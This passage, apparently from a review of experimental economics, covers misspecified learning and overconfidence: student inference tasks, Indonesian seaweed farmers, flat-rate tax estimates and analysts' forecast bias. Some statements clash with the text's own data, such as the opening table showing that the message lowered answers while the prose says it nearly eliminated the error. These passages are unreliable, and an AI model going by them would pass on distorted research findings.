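| What students knew at the start | Extra help | Average answer after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate and accuracy | None | 54% |
| Base rate and accuracy | A message after round one that their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Base rate and accuracy | A running summary of results | 44% |
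| Neither | None | 46% |
| Neither | A running summary of results | 41% |

The message nearly eliminated the error, although students still had to find the right answer themselves. This suggests that they had been too sure of their first answer to learn much from the results. In another version, students could stop looking at results at any time and keep their current answer for the remaining rounds. Only half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of the uninformed. Esponda and colleagues estimate that overconfidence in the first answer and inattention to later results contributed about equally to the gap between the two groups.

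These results count against treating base-rate neglect as a fixed flaw in how people update, because such a flaw should have persisted after the message. They also count against the strictest version of misspecified learning, in which the agent uses all her data and never doubts her model. The students look more like the inattentive instructor who did not keep his students' first scores.

Some students corrected their answer without correcting their model. When the base rate and accuracy changed and everyone was told the new figures, the students who had known the original figures did better than the others but still partly neglected the base rate. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) tested a simpler principle, that a positive signal should raise a belief and a negative one should lower it. Most students violated this principle at first and learned to follow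 it from feedback, but only half of those who learned it still followed it after the numbers changed.

The 2024 experiments also included a voting problem, in which one option is always better for a voter who considers only the cases where her vote decides the outcome. Voters who overlook this think they are choosing how much risk to take. Again, those who knew the relevant probabilities learned less from feedback. When the researchers described the options in a more complicated way, people were less confident in their first answers, and knowing the probabilities no longer reduced how much they learned.

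### How people choose a model

In other experiments, people have to find a model themselves. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2026 review, discusses closely related work by Chad Kendall and Ryan Oprea. In experiments they published in 2024, people saw data generated by simple rules and predicted what would come next. People often failed to find a rule that worked. When several rules fitted the data, they tended to choose the same simple ones. These results support the assumption that people use simple models, but not that they estimate them well.

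In experiments from 2025, Chiara Aina and Florian Schneider gave people competing models and observed how they combined them. The most common response was to rely entirely on the model that fitted best. Suppose that one model implies a 90 per cent chance of success and another implies 30 per cent, and that the data justify weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A Bayesian would put the chance of success at 66 per cent. Someone who uses only the better-fitting model would put it at 90 per cent, which is too confident even if one of the two models is true.

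### Tests of misguided learning

Heidhues and his colleagues' theory of overconfidence predicts that people who overrate their ability will blame disappointing results on their circumstances, and that this misjudgment of their circumstances will grow as they act on it.

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave 128 students a short intelligence test and ranked each of them against 19 earlier participants. Students in the lowest fifth had an ability score of 20, those in the next fifth 40, and so on up to 100. They were not told their scores, but they stated how likely they thought each possible score was. Forty-two students assigned zero probability to their true score and to every lower one, so their models were misspecified.

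Each student then managed a project whose quality $\varphi$ was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. A student with ability $a$ who invested $e$ made a profit of

$$(a+e)\,\varphi-\frac{e^2}{2},$$

so the best investment equalled the project's quality. Over 1,000 periods, students made 28 investment decisions and received noisy reports of whether profits were good or bad. For half of them, the reports reflected their own investments. For the others, the reports always reflected an investment of 100.

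Suppose a student's score is 40 but she is sure it is 80, and her project has a quality of 60. If the reports reflect an investment of 100, she will eventually conclude that the quality $\varphi$ is about 47, the solution to $(80+100)\varphi=(40+100)\times60$. If they reflect her own investments, her belief and investment $e$ both settle at 40, where $(80+e)e=(40+e)\times60$. Learning from her own choices should therefore make her investment almost seven points worse.

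Overconfident students did become pessimistic. Near the end, they invested about 42 on average, compared with an average best investment of 53. A Bayesian with the same initial beliefs would have invested 36, so the students' error was about two thirds of the predicted size. Students whose models included the truth invested about the right amount.

But learning from their own choices did not leave students further from the truth. Near the end, overconfident students invested 10 points too little if the reports reflected their own investments and nearly 12 points too little if the reports did not. Halfway through, the gaps had been 14 and 6 points, as the theory suggests, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only 42 overconfident students, the final comparison is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the seven points in the example.

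Özyılmaz attributes the result to changes in students' beliefs about themselves. By the end, overconfident students rated their ability about six points lower than a Bayesian with the same initial beliefs would have. The fall seemed larger among students who learned from their own investments, though again the difference was not significant.

In every period, students saw what a Bayesian would infer about the project at each possible ability score, and a calculator worked out the best investment given their beliefs. Their pessimism therefore did not come from poor arithmetic, but the experiment does not show whether they would have drawn the same conclusions without this help.

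Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found that errors grow when people learn from their own choices. They studied 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, who took an intelligence test. In each of six rounds, each man made four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. His payoff increased with his rank on the test, the hidden number and the accuracy of his guess. In half of the rounds, the payoff he saw after each guess reflected that guess. In the other half, the payoffs he saw after later guesses still reflected his first one.

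Suppose the hidden number is 0 and a man overrates his rank by 10 percentage points. If he never doubts his rank, the payoffs in the experiment should lead him to guess 0, then −2, −3 and −4, much as the overconfident politician kept closing his economy. If he gets no new feedback after the first guess, he should stay at −2. The 79 overconfident men in the experiment behaved similarly.

| Guess | Change in average error since the first guess, with new feedback | Without new feedback |
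|---|---|---|
| Second | −3.7 | −3.4 |
| Third | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Fourth | −4.5 | −3.0 |

The movement was about 40 per cent smaller than the theory predicts for men who never revise their view of themselves. The men did revise it, and the overconfident ones overrated their rank by an average of 29 percentage points before the task and 17 afterwards.

Another 155 participants did the same task with payoffs that depended on a stranger's test result. Men who overrated the stranger made smaller errors about the hidden number than men who overrated themselves, and more of them ended up with an accurate view of the rank (27 per cent against 18). But men who had underrated themselves corrected their view more often than men who had underrated a stranger. The statistical problem was the same in both versions, so a wrong model alone cannot explain the difference. People seem to protect a flattering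 view of themselves, which is closer to an assumed bias.

An earlier experiment found no sign of misguided learning. In Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, students took five tests, which a computer marked too harshly by giving credit for only some of the correct answers. Students saw only their marks. The researchers inferred how harsh students thought the marker was from their bids to take another test with correct marking. Overconfident students thought it was harsher than other students did, but they already thought so after the first test, and further feedback had no significant effect.

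This result may depend on when Marray and colleagues began measuring beliefs. In the Bonn experiment, about four fifths of the shift among overconfident men came right after the first piece of feedback. A comparison that starts after the first test leaves out that shift and covers only the smaller changes that follow.

The largest test is *Misguided Effort* (2025), by Christoph Drobner and Yeşim Orhun. Its 2,011 American participants worked in an artificial labour market where pay depended on either luck or relative performance (Drobner 2025, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*). They saw what they earned, judged how well effort paid and chose how hard to work on the next task. Overconfident people blamed low earnings on low returns to effort and then worked less, while underconfident people made the opposite mistake.

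People might also work less because poor results discourage them. In *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, Drobner and Orhun (2023) planned to rule this out by preventing participants from learning anything about their own ability. The results therefore support the claim that a wrong view of oneself leads to a wrong view of the world, which leads to a poor decision. Participants chose their effort only after the initial feedback, so the experiment does not test whether the mistake keeps growing.

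All these experiments begin with people who are already overconfident. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, ask whether a wrong way of learning can produce overconfidence. They suggest that investors judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realised, not by the performance of their whole portfolio. Suppose an investor buys ten shares, and five rise by 10 per cent while five fall by 10 per cent. If she sells the five that rose and keeps the rest, every sale makes a profit even though she has gained nothing overall.

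Customers of a Dutch bank who sold more often at a gain were also more overconfident about their investing, though this is only a correlation. Gödker and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, where judging their skill by the investments they had sold also led participants to take more risk.

### Farmers who overlooked pod size

People outside the laboratory have had much longer to correct their mistakes. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian seaweed farmers, who attach pieces of seaweed called pods to lines in the sea and harvest them about five weeks later. The farmers had done this for 18 years on average. Of the 489 farmers surveyed, 86 per cent could not say how large their pods were and 87 per cent would not guess the best size, though almost all knew how far apart they placed their lines.

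The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the farmer's own pods into small, medium and large, and compared how well they grew. The median farmer could have raised his income by an estimated 7 per cent by replacing his average size with the best of these three. For the other 52, the researchers tried a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain was 38 per cent. They also compared two distances between pods. The 15 centimetres that most farmers already used was best on 80 per cent of the plots. Most farmers had therefore chosen well on spacing, which they paid attention to, but not on pod size, which they ignored.

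These gains are only estimates, because the researchers did not measure the farmers' later incomes. They assumed that seaweed prices would stay the same and that farmers would change nothing else.

*Learning Through Noticing* reports large differences in pod size within a single farmer's plot, so a lack of variation cannot explain why the farmers had not learned the best size. They had been producing informative data for years without looking at it. By contrast, the advertisers that Kaji and colleagues describe stop learning because their campaigns become too similar.

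The farmers watched the trials or helped with them, and they had access to all the measurements. But they changed how they farmed only after the researchers gave them a summary of how each pod size had performed on their own plots. This fits selective attention better than a model that rules out any effect of pod size, because a farmer with such a model would have ignored the summary too.

However, the researchers also talked each farmer through his summary, which highlighted the most productive method. Some farmers may have changed methods because an apparent expert told them what worked, without seeing the relationship for themselves. A version of the experiment with the same recommendation but no summary of the data would help separate these explanations.

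### Taxpayers who apply one rate

In an experiment, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky paid Americans for accurate estimates of the federal income tax due at various incomes. They found that about 40 per cent of people use a flat-rate shortcut, applying their own average rate at every income. They found no evidence that people apply their marginal rate instead.

Under a progressive tax, people who apply their own average tax rate to other incomes underestimate the tax on higher incomes and overestimate it on lower ones. Suppose the tax is 10 per cent on the first \$50,000 and 30 per cent on anything above. Someone who earns \$100,000 pays \$20,000, or 20 per cent on average. If she applies that rate to an income of \$150,000, she expects a tax of \$30,000, but the true figure is \$35,000. At \$50,000 she expects \$10,000 instead of \$5,000. The assumption that people simply underestimate taxes would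 not explain this second error.

This is good evidence that many people simplify the schedule in a particular way, but weaker evidence about learning, because it does not show how they came to use the shortcut or whether experience would lead them to drop it. People could also look up the tax schedule, whereas the saver can learn about her returns only from her own record.

### Forecasts at different horizons

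Professional forecasters have plenty of data and strong reasons to use it well. *Noise in Expectations* (De Silva and Thesmar, 2021) compares stock analysts' forecasts of American companies' earnings from 1990 to 2020 with statistical forecasts based on public data. The analysts were more accurate than the statistical forecasts one year ahead but less accurate two and three years ahead.

De Silva and Thesmar separated the difference in accuracy into three parts:

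- Analysts' private information helped their forecasts by about the same amount at every horizon.
- Bias, the part of their errors that was predictable, grew with the horizon. Three years ahead, it cost analysts more than twice as much accuracy as their private information gained them.
- Noise, which had no relation to the information they had, also grew. Three years ahead, it cost about one and a half times what their information gained.

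This separation depends on analysts being right on average about what their private information means. Analysts may also publish forecasts that differ from what they believe, for instance to please the companies they cover.

Diagnostic expectations, in their simple form, imply the opposite pattern for bias, because the exaggeration fades with the effect of the news. De Silva and Thesmar show that several other theories have the same problem, because they assume that forecasters know the data-generating process, which an analyst who uses too few lags does not. For the firm whose profits depend on two lags, the table compares this analyst's bias with that of a diagnostic forecaster whose distortion parameter $\theta$ is 0.5. Each figure is the root-mean-square bias as a share of the standard deviation of profits.

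| Periods ahead | One lag instead of two | Diagnostic expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The short model therefore matches the direction of the evidence, at least for a few periods. Its bias eventually shrinks as well, because someone using it also expects profits to return to their average. It does not explain the noise, since analysts with the same model and information would make identical forecasts.

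De Silva and Thesmar propose that each analyst combines a rational forecast with a rough guess, which depends on the latest earnings and contains random error. In their model, analysts rely more on the guess when earnings are harder to predict, as they are at longer horizons. This fits both the bias and the noise in forecasts, and it implies that analysts disagree more at longer horizons, which they do. But de Silva and Thesmar assume this forecasting rule rather than derive it from learning, so their explanation is an assumed bias, although a different one from diagnostic expectations.

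Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown data-generating processes by running an experiment. They asked people to forecast artificial series in which each value depended on the previous one, and randomly varied how persistent the series were. People overreacted to the latest value. They overreacted more when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

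The short model produces this pattern only if it takes a particular form. A person who fits one lag to the level of the series has the correct model and will eventually forecast well. But she could instead predict each change from the previous one, like the intuitive forecaster of Fuster and colleagues. If the series has no persistence, the best-fitting coefficient is then −0.5. When the series jumps from 0 to 1, she forecasts 0.5 for the next period and 0.75 for the one after, although the best forecast is 0 for both. The table shows how far her forecasts exceed the best ones after such a jump, again with $\theta=0.5$ for the diagnostic forecaster.

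| Persistence of the series | Model of changes, one period ahead | Two periods ahead | Diagnostic expectations, one period ahead | Two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model of changes reproduces both findings. With diagnostic expectations, people would not overreact to a series without persistence, because today's value would contain no news about tomorrow's. But the experiment does not show that people think in changes, and a model in which they fit levels instead predicts no lasting bias. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute their results instead to the effort of using past information. A person who mostly remembers the latest value will give it too much weight, even if her model is correct.

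### Different causes of the same belief

Suppose a student still answers 80 per cent after 200 rounds. She may have ruled out every other answer, ignored the results, or studied them but revised her belief too little. A running summary helps if she ignored the results or struggles to combine them, because it collects and combines them for her. The success of the summaries therefore shows that most students had not ruled out the truth, but not whether they ignored the results or updated badly. Informed students also stopped looking sooner, which is better evidence of inattention.

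Even asking people directly about their beliefs may not reveal whether their model is wrong. Özyılmaz classified a student's model as misspecified if the student gave their true score a probability of zero. Yet 22 per cent of overconfident students moved from zero to a positive probability by the end, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Of the students who had initially given their true score some probability, 13 per cent moved to zero, although their noisy feedback could not rule that score out. Some students may have answered zero when they meant "very unlikely".

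This matters because a correct model can produce the same pessimism. Özyılmaz shows that a student who gives some weight to her true score and the rest to higher ones should also come to underrate her project, and that learning from her own investments should make her error worse. If reports always reflect an investment of 100, she cannot separate her ability from the quality of her project, however much data she sees. Someone who saw only her investments could not tell whether she had ruled out the truth or lacked the data to find it.

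A better test would give people a chance to obtain that data. Drobner and Orhun (2026, *Misguided Inference and Asymmetric Correction*) registered an experiment in August 2026 in which people can move between environments. They expect overconfident people to be more likely than underconfident people to choose environments where they think ability matters more, and therefore to correct more of their error. Someone who had completely ruled out being less able than she thinks would keep her view of herself even in those environments.
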